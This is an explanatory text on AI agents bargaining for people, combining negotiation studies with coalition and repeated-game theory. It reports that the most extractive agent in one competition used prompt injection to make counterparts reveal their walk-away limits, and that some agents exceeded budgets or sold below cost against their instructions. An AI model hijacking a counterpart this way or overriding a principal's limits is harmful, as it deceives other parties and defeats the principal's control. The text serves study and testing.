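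Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This gap exaggerates the effect of a weak buyer, because the two averages cover different items. For the same item, Haiku buyers paid an estimated $2.45 more than Opus buyers. Even this estimate may be too high, since Opus agents may also have been better at finding good opportunities.

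The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. The 28 people who had each model in one of the two mixed markets could compare what the models had bought and sold for them side by side, but only 17 preferred Opus's results, while 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to pass the usual 5% threshold. So some people may have noticed, but the survey suggests that a principal's satisfaction is a poor test of an agent's skill.

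Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, which accounted for almost all of the difference. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

The volunteers were colleagues spending money they had just been given, and one asked for an agent that would not come across as a haggler. Strangers or companies would probably put more pressure on a weak agent. The short interviews also left gaps in what the agents knew about their owners. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

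### The advantage of the stronger model

An earlier experiment with more models found a larger gap between strong and weak agents. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real cars, electronics and homes. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, bargained best overall, and the much older GPT-3.5 bargained worst. Among six versions of the open model Qwen2.5, those with more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) got better terms in both roles.

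The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers facing a GPT-3.5 seller, but by 14.9 points between the best and worst sellers facing a GPT-3.5 buyer. One possible reason is that the seller knew the lowest price it could accept, while the buyer had to guess. Project Deal found no such difference between buyers' and sellers' models, but each agent there knew only its own owner's limits.

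As in the double auction, the sellers had to trade off price against the chance of a sale. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit per sale but closed few sales. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Qwen models closed many, with little profit on each. GPT-4.1 balanced profit per sale with the number of sales and earned 13.3 times GPT-3.5's total profit.

The experiment also varied the buyer's budget. For a product with a retail price of 1,000 and a wholesale cost of 700, the five budgets would be 1,200, 1,000, 850, 700 and 560. At the lowest budget, no price can satisfy both sides, so any deal requires at least one agent to break its instructions. Buyer agents sometimes exceeded their budgets, and sellers sometimes sold below cost. Some buyers even paid more than the retail price, although they knew what it was.

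Buyers with high budgets also gave in more readily, although they were told to get the lowest possible price. A low budget forces a buyer to hold out for a discount, but a budget of 1,200 gives it no reason to concede more than a budget of 1,000 would. Under Nash's axiom of contraction independence, if the buyer would agree to 900 with a budget of 1,200, cutting the budget to 1,000 should not change the deal, because it only rules out higher prices. An agent that treats its budget as a guide to a reasonable price violates that axiom, and a principal can avoid the problem by giving the agent a lower limit.

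### What the instructions can change

Project Deal found that asking agents to bargain aggressively had little effect, but carefully written instructions can matter a lot. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents and test them in practice rounds. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so any difference between them came from the instructions. Every agent then bargained with every other over a chair, a lease and a job offer, in about 120,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan, the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covers more than 180,000.

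Agents told to be warm and friendly reached agreement more often. When they did agree, they got less than other agents, while agents told to be dominant got more. In the lease and job negotiations, where the parties could trade concessions on different issues, warm agents still earned more overall because fewer of their talks failed. This result fits Rasmusen's model, in which toughness raises the risk of breakdown, although bargaining theory does not model friendliness as such.

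The agent that captured the most value for itself used prompt injection, which means hiding commands for the other model in an ordinary message. It got its counterparts to reveal their limits, the worst terms they would accept, then pushed for those terms. When an agent reveals its limit on command, it bargains as if the counterparty already knew that limit, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not apply. The method won value, but counterparts rated their dealings with this agent among the worst in the competition. Those ratings came from other AI agents, although they correlated moderately with human ratings.

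The overall winner instructed its agent to plan before bargaining. The agent worked out its goals, its acceptable range, its walk-away point and what the other side probably wanted, and it guarded those notes against prompt injection. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value captured and the 99th for value created. An analyst needs the same information to make a prediction, such as the agent's fallback and its counterpart's likely limits.

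### Accepting the first offer

Two-party tests leave out one of a buyer's main sources of bargaining power, the chance to deal with someone else. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, Bansal, Hua and colleagues simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about prices and features, and paid for the offer it chose. An order had value only if it met every requirement. If a customer valued a suitable meal at $22, a $10 order that met every requirement left the customer $12 better off, while an $8 order from a restaurant without the required outdoor seating left the customer $8 worse off.

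When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. All the models did worse with a more realistic search. Increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' gains further, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A rational buyer could not lose from a longer list, because it could ignore the extra results.

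Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found, and all tended to accept the first proposal. This gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Accepting a first offer is rational in Rubinstein's model, where an agent gains nothing by waiting, but in a market with many sellers, the next seller may make a much better offer. A buyer's agent that never waits gives up that outside option, and sellers that learn this have less reason to compete on price or quality.

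### The same total from different behaviour

Deals between two parties can also affect others who might have traded with them. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), Qian, Zhu and colleagues studied this in a three-player game. The game uses chips of two, three or four colours, and each player starts with ten of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has its own private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and $1 a chip. The players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two accept or decline. If both accept, one of them is picked at random to make the trade. After nine turns, each player's payoff is the increase in the value of its chips.

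Qian and colleagues had 216 people play the game in groups of three, then gave the same starting positions to groups of AI agents. They compared each group's gains with the most a planner could achieve by knowing everyone's values and leaving no one worse off. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result suggests that no group with private information can reliably reach that maximum.

Groups of Bayesian agents did best, with 74% to 80% of the maximum. A Bayesian agent is a program that assigns probabilities to the other players' possible values, rules out any value that a player's response contradicts, and makes the offer with the highest expected gain. People and GPT-4o agents both achieved 54% to 69%, depending on the number of colours, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45%.

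People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and others often declined. GPT-4o made generous offers, occasionally giving as many as five chips for one, and other GPT-4o agents usually accepted. Some of its offers would have left it worse off. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave, and the other players often refused.

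The similar totals do not show that GPT-4o can replace a human negotiator, because every group contained only one kind of player. Suppose each trade creates a gain of $2, and a generous agent offers $1.80 of it to the other side. If both agents do this and take turns proposing, each averages $1 per trade. If the other agent instead keeps $1.80 whenever it proposes, and the generous agent accepts, the generous agent averages only 20 cents, although the total is still $2 per trade. Qian and colleagues did not test mixed groups, but they warn that more demanding counterparts could exploit agents that concede so readily.

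### How one trade changes the next

In one game, Player 3 valued a blue chip at 30 cents and a red one at 10 cents. On the first turn, it gave Player 1 nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the second turn, Player 2 offered ten blue chips for ten red ones. Player 3 would have gained $2 by making this trade from its starting position, but it had only one red chip left.

The first trade also affected Player 2, which had no part in it. Player 2 could no longer get ten red chips from Player 3, and Player 1 had just given up blue chips for red ones, so it was unlikely to want the opposite trade. GPT-4o agents often lost later opportunities as Player 3 did, because they committed their chips early. A two-party prediction that values each trade separately leaves out these lost opportunities. An analyst can include them by counting the trades a party could still make later as part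 of its disagreement payoff.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game to study how people work with an AI negotiator. It identifies a second effect on the third player. Every offer and response reveals something about a player's values, so a trade can help the third player make better offers.

Their 243 participants each played three games, with a different kind of help in each. An adviser proposed a move that the person could change, a coach commented on the person's own plan, and a delegate made the move without asking. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column of the table compares each group's gains, as a share of the maximum, with those of people playing without AI.

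| Help available | People who preferred it | Offers made with AI help | Change in the group's gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44.0% | 54.9% | +0.6 percentage points |
| Coach | 15.2% | 43.4% | +2.6 percentage points |
| Delegate | 19.3% | 48.5% | +8.4 percentage points |

The remaining 21.4% preferred no help. People with an adviser changed 29.4% of the offers it suggested, most often by making the trade smaller. Only 30.5% of people with a coach changed their offer after hearing its comments. The model took about 10 of the 60 seconds allowed for each turn, which left people less time to consider its advice.

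The benefit of delegating is uncertain. The gain of 8.4 points has a p-value of 0.033, which rises to 0.10 after a correction for testing three kinds of help. Participants were also not randomly assigned to play with or without AI, because the comparison group came from the earlier experiment.

In games with a delegate, people who never used it to make an offer earned about 22% more than people in the comparison group. Delegates may have helped the players around them, but Zhu, Thain and colleagues caution that the people who chose to play for themselves may have been better bargainers. Adviser games had about as many good AI offers, yet people who made their own offers in those games gained nothing.

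### What newer models have improved

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, more capable models captured more of the available gains and were less likely to sign contracts that left them worse off than no deal. Much also depends on the software around the model, as the chip game shows. Qian and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash could not reliably propose valid trades. Zhu, Thain and colleagues gave the same model more elaborate instructions and made it answer in a fixed format. Groups of these agents then achieved 59.5% of the maximum, compared with 53.7% for people.

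The tendency to accept first offers has not clearly declined. Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested showed it, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with long lists than the older GPT-4o, though more reasoning might have helped GPT-5. These models and those in Project Deal date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

Improvements in models do not remove the stronger model's advantage either, because the split depends on the difference between the two agents. If a seller upgrades its agent and the buyer does not, the buyer can end up with worse terms than before.

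### Testing an agent before trusting a predicted split

An analyst should test the exact model and instructions that the principal will use, in the role the agent will play. The analyst should first assign each side a limit and a fallback and calculate the predicted terms. If the sides have private information, the target should be the best result any procedure could achieve, such as the 84% of possible gains in the double auction.

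The agent should then face weaker, equally strong and stronger counterparts, including at least one that bargains hard and one that tries prompt injection. Some counterparts should not be language models, because mistakes can go unnoticed when two copies of a generous model bargain with each other. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) provides a useful design. It places language models in a market with rule-based, optimising and trained negotiators, checks that offers are valid in the same way for all of them, and makes an agent forfeit the day if it repeatedly fails to answer in time.

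Some test cases should have no acceptable deal, to see whether the agent walks away. Others should change only something irrelevant, such as raising a budget that is already high enough, adding unsuitable sellers or changing which of two equally fast sellers replies first. If such a change alters the agreed terms, the prediction has left out something that affects the agent's choices. Separate software should also enforce spending limits, because agents sometimes ignore the limits in their instructions.

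The main measure is the principal's average payoff over all negotiations, including those that fail. If the fallback is worth zero, an agent that closes 90% of its negotiations and gets 45 from each deal averages 40.5. An agent that gets 60 from each deal but closes only 60% averages 36. Qian and colleagues also recommend checking how the agent bargains and whether its conduct fits the principal's intentions and tolerance for risk. The records should therefore show how often the agent accepted a first offer, revealed its limit or missed a better trade later.

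Vaccaro and colleagues found that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough to identify a consistent winner in their competition. Estimating a small difference in price may take more negotiations. If the measured split differs consistently from the predicted one, the analyst should use the measured split and repeat the test whenever either side changes its model.

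## Check whether the division is fair and whether a group would leave

With two parties, the only alternative to a deal is no deal. When there are three, two of them can make their own deal and leave out the third. The analyst then has to check whether any group would do better by leaving and whether each party's share reflects what it contributes.

### What each group can earn

Both checks start from the characteristic function, v. For every coalition S, v(S) is the total its members can earn together without anyone else. Using v requires that members can divide this total however they like and that the remaining agents' actions don't affect it. The second condition is false for the three sellers.

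Suppose agent A holds a dataset, and agents B and C each have enough computing power to use it. The dataset is worth 60 if A works with B, C or both, so v(AB) = v(AC) = v(ABC) = 60, and v is zero for every other coalition.

### The core

The core contains every division that no coalition can improve on by leaving. Let N be the grand coalition and x(S) the total that the members of S receive. A division is in the core if it meets two conditions:

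- x(N) = v(N), so the parties divide exactly what they earn together.
- x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

In the example, A and B must receive at least 60 between them, or they would leave C out. The total is 60, so C gets nothing. B gets nothing either, because the same reasoning applies to A and C. The only division in the core is therefore (60, 0, 0), which gives A all 60.

Competition between B and C produces this result. If A and B agreed on 30 each, C could offer A 40. B would then have to offer A more than 40, and the bidding would continue until A had everything.

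### The Shapley value

The Shapley value pays each agent its average contribution. Suppose the agents join one at a time, and each receives the amount that its arrival adds to the total:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 60 | 0 | 0 |
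| Average | 40 | 10 | 10 |

With n agents, the share of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and s is the number of agents in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second is what i then adds.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this division satisfies four axioms:

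- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the agents do two separate jobs, dividing the earnings of each job and adding up the shares gives the same result as dividing the combined earnings.

None of the axioms requires that a group should have no reason to leave.

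### When the stable division and the fair one differ

The core division of (60, 0, 0) is stable, but many people would call it unfair because the dataset is worthless without computing power, and whichever agent supplies that power gets nothing for it. The Shapley division of (40, 10, 10) rewards B and C, but it is unstable because A and C together receive 50 and could earn 60 by leaving B out. They could split the 60 into 45 for A and 15 for C, for example.

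The two concepts disagree here because B and C can replace each other. C adds 60 when it joins A alone but nothing when it joins A and B. If no agent's contribution shrinks as a coalition grows, the Shapley value is in the core. For example, if the job needed all three agents, the Shapley value would be 20 each, and no smaller group could earn anything by leaving. An analyst should therefore expect the two concepts to disagree where several agents offer the same thing, as many copies of one language model might.

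Which division is more likely depends on when the parties commit. If all three sign a binding agreement before A looks for rival offers, (40, 10, 10) can last. If A can still switch partners, its share should move towards 60.

### When B and C bargain as one

B and C can protect themselves by agreeing to deal with A only as a pair. That leaves two parties, and neither can earn anything without the other. The Shapley rule now gives the pair 30, or 15 each, and A's share drops from 40 to 30. The core now contains every division of the 60 between A and the pair, so A can no longer count on getting everything.

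The total is still 60, so all of the pair's gain comes from A. The pact also has to be binding. Without enforcement, A could offer B 20 to break it, which is more than the 15 B would get from the pact, and A would keep 40.

The calculation also depends on what counts as one agent, which matters for software that an owner can copy. Suppose B's owner offers the same computing power through two agents, either of which could do the whole job. The Shapley value becomes 45 for A and 5 for each of the other three agents. B's owner still gets 10 in total, but C's share halves, although nobody has more to offer. An analyst should check who owns and controls the agents before calculating their shares.

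### When no division is stable

Suppose any two of three agents, D, E and F, can earn 100 together, and all three together also earn 100. A core division would have to give each pair at least 100. These three requirements add up to 300 and count each agent twice, so the agents would need at least 150 in total. They have only 100, so the core is empty.

The Bondareva-Shapley theorem gives a general test for whether the core is empty. In this test, each agent has one day, which it can divide among several coalitions. A coalition that works for half a day earns half its value, and all its members must be present while it works. The core is non-empty exactly when no way of dividing the agents' days earns more than the grand coalition earns in a full day. Here, each of the three pairs can work for half a day, which fills every agent's day. The pairs earn 3 × 50 = 150, more than the grand coalition's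 100, so the core is empty. In the dataset example, every coalition that earns anything needs A, who has only one day, so no division of the days can earn more than 60.

Size can be misleading in such games. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bachrach, Everett and colleagues describe a parliament with two parties of 49 seats and one of 2, where 50 seats are enough to govern. Any two parties can form a government, so this is the same game as the one between D, E and F. The Shapley value gives each party a third, because the smallest party has as many ways to form a government as the others.

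### What to expect when the core is empty

If the agents can withdraw from a deal, coalitions are likely to keep shifting. D and E may agree on 50 each, but F can offer E 60 and keep 40. D, left with nothing, can then offer F 50, and so on.

If the first accepted offer is final, the result depends on who makes it. Suppose one of three identical agents is chosen at random to propose a division of 100, a rejection leads to another random choice of proposer, and each agent has a discount factor of 0.9. Before a proposer is chosen, each agent expects an average of 33.3. An agent that rejects an offer therefore expects 33.3 one round later, which is worth 30 now. The proposer offers 30 to one partner, keeps 70 and gives the third agent nothing.

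With two parties, the benefit of going first disappears as the delay between offers shrinks, but with three, the proposer's share falls only from 70 to 66.7 because the proposer can still leave one agent out.

A fixed order of proposers can produce an even more one-sided division. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) analyzes a game in which Alice, Bob and Carol propose in turn and two votes are enough to pass a proposal. If the game reached the third round, Carol would make a deal with Bob and leave Alice with nothing. Alice would therefore accept a share of zero from Bob in the second round, and Bob would keep everything. Because Carol would get nothing in the second round, she will accept a share of zero from Alice in the first, and Alice takes everything. People in the study's laboratory games did not bargain like this. As the number of rounds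 rose from one to three, the first proposer's share fell and the outcomes became more equal. AI agents could produce less equal divisions than people under the same rules if they calculate further ahead.

What happens when someone leaves also affects whether all the agents end up in one agreement. The core assumes that a group can leave and immediately start earning on its own. In *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026), cancelling an agreement instead returns the parties to the arrangements they had before signing it. In this model, bringing everyone together always creates a surplus, and the members of a new agreement share the surplus it adds. Heitzig proves that under these conditions a grand coalition lasts once it has formed.

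Such a coalition can still be very unequal. Suppose D, E and F could earn 120 together, any two of them could earn 100, and each new agreement divides its surplus equally. If D and E sign first, they get 50 each. Admitting F adds 20, which brings the shares to 56.7, 56.7 and 6.7. F accepts because it would otherwise get nothing. The core is empty here too, because giving every pair at least 100 would take a total of 150, but F cannot split D and E once they have signed.

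With four or more agents, the grand coalition may never form. Heitzig shows that it forms if the agents care little about the future, or if every agent prefers every possible grand coalition to every smaller arrangement. If neither condition holds, it is an open question whether agents could form and dissolve smaller coalitions at random forever. Such endless cycling is harder to rule out with automated negotiators, because when a round takes seconds, an agent loses almost nothing by holding out for a better division.

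### The least core and the nucleolus

When the core is empty, every division gives some group a reason to leave. The least core measures how strong that reason is. It lowers the amount each coalition must receive from v(S) to v(S) − ε and finds the smallest ε for which some division meets every requirement. For D, E and F, that division gives each agent 33.3. Each pair then receives 66.7 but could earn 100 on its own, so ε is 33.3.

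The equal division would hold if every pair had to pay at least 33.3 to leave, so a marketplace operator could compare ε with the deposit a pair would forfeit. If the deposit is only 10, the operator should not expect the agreement to last.

The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, always selects a single division. For each coalition, it takes what the members receive minus what they could earn together on their own. It makes the smallest of these margins as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. If the core is not empty, the nucleolus lies inside it.

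| Situation | Core | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A can work with B or C | (60, 0, 0) only | (40, 10, 10) | (60, 0, 0) |
| B and C bargain as one | Any division of 60 between A and the pair | 30 for A, 30 for the pair | 30 for A, 30 for the pair |
| Any two of D, E and F earn 100 | Empty | 33.3 each | 33.3 each |

The nucleolus suits an arbitrator who mainly wants to keep a group together. It does not make the division fairer to replaceable agents, since B and C still get nothing in the first case.

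### Computing the shares for many agents

This is difficult because there are so many possible coalitions. Five agents can form 31, twenty can form about a million, and fifty can form about 10¹⁵. Finding a coalition's value may require running that team on the job. Even when a simple formula gives the coalition values, as in a voting game, computing the Shapley value exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of agents grows.

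Analysts usually approximate the Shapley value by Monte Carlo sampling, drawing random orders of joining and averaging what each agent adds. In the dataset example, B adds 60 in a sixth of the orders and nothing in the rest, so its true share is 10. With 100 random orders, the estimate of that share has a standard error of 2.2, which is large for a value of 10. With 10,000 orders, the error falls to 0.22. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses both exact and Monte Carlo calculations for simulated agents but leaves tests on real language models to a later study.

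A trained model can also estimate the shares. Bachrach and colleagues generated 3,000 voting games with known Shapley values, trained a small neural network on 80% of them, and found that it predicted the values for the rest well. Such a network is reliable only for games like those in its training data.

The analyst can check the core by solving a linear programme with one constraint per coalition. To avoid listing every constraint, the analyst can start with a few, find the coalition that would gain most by leaving, add its constraint and solve again. Computing the nucleolus requires solving a series of such programmes, which is practical for up to about 20 agents when each coalition's value also has to be computed.

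### What learning agents agreed on

Bachrach and colleagues trained groups of five agents by reinforcement learning, in which each agent adjusts its behaviour to increase its own reward. Each agent had a weight, usually near 6, and a team needed a total weight of 15 to win. A randomly chosen agent proposed a team and how to divide the reward. If every member accepted, the game ended and everyone outside the team got nothing.

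After 500,000 training games, the agents' average rewards were close to their Shapley values. In games where power was very unequal, the strongest agents got less than their Shapley value and the weakest got more. Showing the agents the Shapley values did not change this, so the gap did not come from misjudging who was strong.

The averages do not show that the individual agreements were fair. In the game between D, E and F, the random-proposer rule produces divisions like 70, 30 and 0, even though each agent averages its Shapley value of 33.3. An agent that bargains thousands of times may accept this, but one that bargains once could be left with nothing.

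The study did not compare the rewards with the core, which was probably empty in most of its games. When a team can only win or lose, the core is empty unless some agent belongs to every winning team. With these weights, any four of the five agents could usually win without the fifth. The agents still reached lasting agreements because the rules made the first accepted proposal final.

The shares also depended on details that the characteristic function leaves out. In a second version, agents had to walk to a meeting place on a grid before they could form a team. The heaviest agent's share fell sharply as its starting point moved further away, because the others had time to agree without it. A slow connection could put a strong software agent at a similar disadvantage.

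### What language models agreed on

Language-model experiments give weaker evidence about division, partly because many of them fix the shares in advance. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had six agents from three model families form teams to answer questions, and divided each team's value equally among its members. An arrangement counted as stable if no single agent wanted to move. With an ordinary prompt, 41.8% of runs ended in a stable arrangement. With a prompt that made the agents compare skills, coordination costs and value per member, 73.2% did.

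These rates are hard to interpret as evidence that the teams were worth joining. Under the study's payoff formula, each of the six agents would earn more than 0.5 alone, while even a perfectly skilled pair would earn 0.32 per member. The only stable arrangement would be for every agent to work alone. Guo and colleagues tested stability by asking the agents whether they preferred to move, so the results show how often the models' stated preferences settled. The models also date from 2024.

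In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead told language models to negotiate payments using Shapley-style reasoning. In one test, an agent had to pay 1 to pull a lever so that another could escape and collect 10. Neither could gain anything alone, so the Shapley value divides the net gain of 9 equally, and the agent that escapes should pay 5.5 to the one that pulls the lever. Hua and colleagues report that their method led agents to cooperate where ordinary negotiation had failed to settle how to divide the reward.

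This shows that agents can follow a given fairness rule, but not that self-interested agents would arrive at one. The formula for dividing rewards after a task also differs from the Shapley value, because it uses only what each agent adds to the full team. In the lever game, it would credit each agent with 9 when there is only 9 to divide. In the dataset example, it would give A 60 and the others nothing, which is the core division. Anyone who relies on a system advertised as giving "Shapley" shares should test it on a small case with a known answer.

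Voting rules can also affect whether an agreement leaves a group worse off. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), GPT-4.1 played three representatives, each told to get the most for its own group. One of them made the final offer, and all three voted on it. In the games where interests conflicted, exactly one available plan made every group better off than the fallback. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each left one group worse off. Under unanimity, only 2 of 24 offers passed, and both made every group better off.

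Unanimity prevents two agents from acting without the third, so any division that gives all three more than the fallback is in the core. But the agents can still end up with the fallback if nobody proposes such a division. In a second set of games with a Qwen model, the fallback gave the three groups 41, 42 and 42. One representative asked for a plan that would give them 51, 58 and 60. The proposer offered 77, 33 and 71 instead, the second representative vetoed it, and all three groups got the fallback.

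Across 60 such games, the representative who stood to lose always asked for a plan that would help everyone. The proposer put such a plan to the vote only 6 times, while random choice would have picked one about 30 times. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Every offer that helped all three groups passed, so the failures came from the proposals, not the votes. The study used short, fixed menus and a single model in all three roles, and stronger models or a mix of models may do better.

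Agents may also join alliances without bargaining much over the terms. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a conquest game with non-binding private deals, language-model agents accepted 67.6% of deals without making a counteroffer, compared with 56.3% for people. Each player was trying to reach a secret objective first, so the game provides little evidence about how agents would divide a joint payoff.

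### Fair to the agents or to the people behind them

The Shapley value treats agents equally if they contribute equally, which may not be fair to the people they represent. In the parliament with 49, 49 and 2 seats, splitting a budget of 100 according to the Shapley value gives each party 33.3. The large parties get 0.68 per seat and the small one gets 16.7. If each seat stands for the same number of voters, the small party's voters get about 25 times as much per person as the large parties' voters.

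A weak agent can also reduce its principal's "fair" share. Suppose B's principal owns the same hardware as C's but uses a less capable agent, so that A and B can earn only 40 together. The Shapley value then gives A 36.7, B 6.7 and C 16.7. B's share has fallen by a third, and C's has risen by two thirds although C has not improved. The rule treats the agent's weakness as a smaller contribution by its principal. A company that chose a cheap agent may have to accept the smaller share, but that result is harder to defend when the principal could not afford a better agent or, like the owners of the weaker agents in Project Deal, did not know that theirs was weaker.

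People may lose out even when their agent is as capable as the others'. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over 12 points, which any two of them could divide, as in the game between D, E and F. All the players were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than the others.

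Exclusion explained only part of the gap. Players labelled as AI took part in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for those labelled human, but Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the gap to worse terms within agreements. The gap remained when all three players had agreed to the deal, and it was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person. An analyst should therefore compare what principals receive, as well as which agents signed. The experiment measured only how people respond to the label, so real AI agents may treat one another differently.

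### People outside the coalition

The core and the Shapley value both leave out effects on anyone outside the coalition, because the characteristic function counts only what the members earn. Suppose A's dataset contains personal records, and using it does harm worth 80 to the people in it. The deal is still worth 60 to A, B and C, so neither the core nor the Shapley value changes. Shapley's efficiency axiom requires only that the parties divide their whole total, not that the agreement benefits society.

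If those people are added to the calculation as a fourth player, the null-player axiom gives them zero, however much the deal harms them, because they add nothing to what any coalition can earn. Their share changes only if they can stop the deal. If no coalition could use the data without their consent, the Shapley value would give them 25, the same as A, and leave 5 each for B and C. The fourth player would still do better to refuse, because 25 would not cover their loss of 80.

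## Test whether the agreement holds when nobody enforces it

The core, the Shapley value and the nucleolus all assume that agreements are binding. Without enforcement, an agreement lasts only if the parties care enough about their future dealings with one another, and an analyst can calculate how much they need to care.

### How patient the parties have to be

In the sellers' market, a seller earns 12 per period by supplying 2 units as agreed, or 16 by supplying 4. Suppose all three sellers supply 2 units as long as everyone has done so, and return permanently to 3 units after any breach. A seller who breaches the agreement then earns 16 once and 9 in every later period.

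With a discount factor of δ, earning 12 in every period is worth 12 + 12δ + 12δ² + …, which adds up to 12/(1 − δ). A seller therefore keeps the agreement if

12/(1 − δ) ≥ 16 + 9δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 12 ≥ 16 − 7δ, so δ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. In general, the lowest discount factor that sustains the agreement is (b − k)/(b − p), where b is the payoff from a breach, k the payoff from keeping the agreement, and p the payoff in each period after a breach. The threat to return to 3 units is credible because that outcome is the market's Nash equilibrium.

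The discount factor reflects both an agent's impatience and the chance that the agents won't meet again. If an agent doesn't mind waiting but each period has a 40% chance of being the last, its discount factor is 0.6, which is barely enough for the agreement to hold. A period is the time the others need to notice a breach and respond. For sellers that check each other's prices daily, an interest rate of 10% a year gives a daily discount factor of 0.9997. Impatience will therefore rarely break an agreement between such agents, but doubt about whether they will meet again might.

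Unequal agreements take more patience to sustain. Suppose the sellers still supply 6 units in total, but one earns 16 and the other two earn 10 each. A seller with the smaller share could earn 14.7 by breaking the agreement, so it needs a discount factor of at least 0.82. The seller with the larger share needs only 0.28, so an analyst should check the party that gains least.

The punishment doesn't have to last forever, which matters if agents sometimes make mistakes. The offender loses at most 3 from one period of competition, less than the 4 it gained by breaking the agreement. Two periods are enough to deter it if the discount factor is at least 0.76.

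### The folk theorem

Many other outcomes can last in the same way. The economist James Friedman proved in 1971 that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the one-period equilibrium. Under mild conditions, later versions extend this to any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Game theorists call these results the folk theorem because the basic idea circulated among them before anyone published it.

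Two sellers can hold the third's profit down to zero by flooding the market. Patient sellers could therefore sustain profits of 12 each, the unequal split of 16, 10 and 10, or a price of 10.26, at which each earns only 1. That low price is bad for the sellers and good for the buyers, and it could persist if any seller that cut its output would face even lower profits for a while.

However, the theorem rules out very little. If the discount factor is above 4/7, the sellers could keep their cartel going, but we still can't tell whether they will form one or which terms they will choose. Repetition also doesn't favour agreements that help outsiders over ones that harm them. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's game, where the public benefits from the quality of a service, each agent gets 9 by keeping quality high, 10 by lowering it once and 2 after the agreement collapses. The agreement to keep quality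 high needs a discount factor of only 1/8, but it relies on the same kind of threat as the cartel.

### What breaks such an agreement

A known last period can undo the whole agreement. If everyone knows that the market closes after day 365, nobody can punish a breach on that day, so every seller will break the agreement then. A breach on day 364 therefore brings no extra punishment, and the same reasoning extends back to day 1. Without a contract or other binding device, self-interested sellers that follow this reasoning never cooperate. People often cooperate in games with a known last round until near the end. The economist David Kreps and three colleagues showed in 1982 that this can be rational if each player has a small doubt about whether the other is purely self-interested. Breaches that cluster near the end are the usual sign of this problem.

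When actions are hidden, an offender can profit from a breach for longer. If the others need five periods to notice, the offender earns 16 in each of those periods, and the agreement holds only if the discount factor is at least 0.89 instead of 0.57. Noise makes this worse, because a fall in price from 16 to 14 could mean that one seller supplied 4 units or that demand dropped. If sellers punish every fall, they will sometimes punish an innocent party, but ignoring falls will invite cheating. Price wars that follow a drop in demand with no breach in the records are a sign of this problem.

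The penalty for breaking the agreement doesn't deter a seller that is scored by rank. If one seller supplies 4 units while the other two supply 2 each, it earns 16 and they earn 8 each, which puts it 8 ahead. Afterwards all three earn the same amount, so it stays 8 ahead whether they compete or cooperate. If a seller cares only about its lead, no discount factor is high enough to prevent this breach. Such a seller may also accept a loss to cause a rival a bigger one.

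Forgiving a breach can be just as damaging. After a breach, all three sellers would rather sign the same agreement again for 12 each than compete for 9. But a seller that expects this can break the agreement, earn 16 once and 12 from then on, so it has no reason to keep its word. If parties repeatedly break and renew the same deal, they probably forgive too easily.

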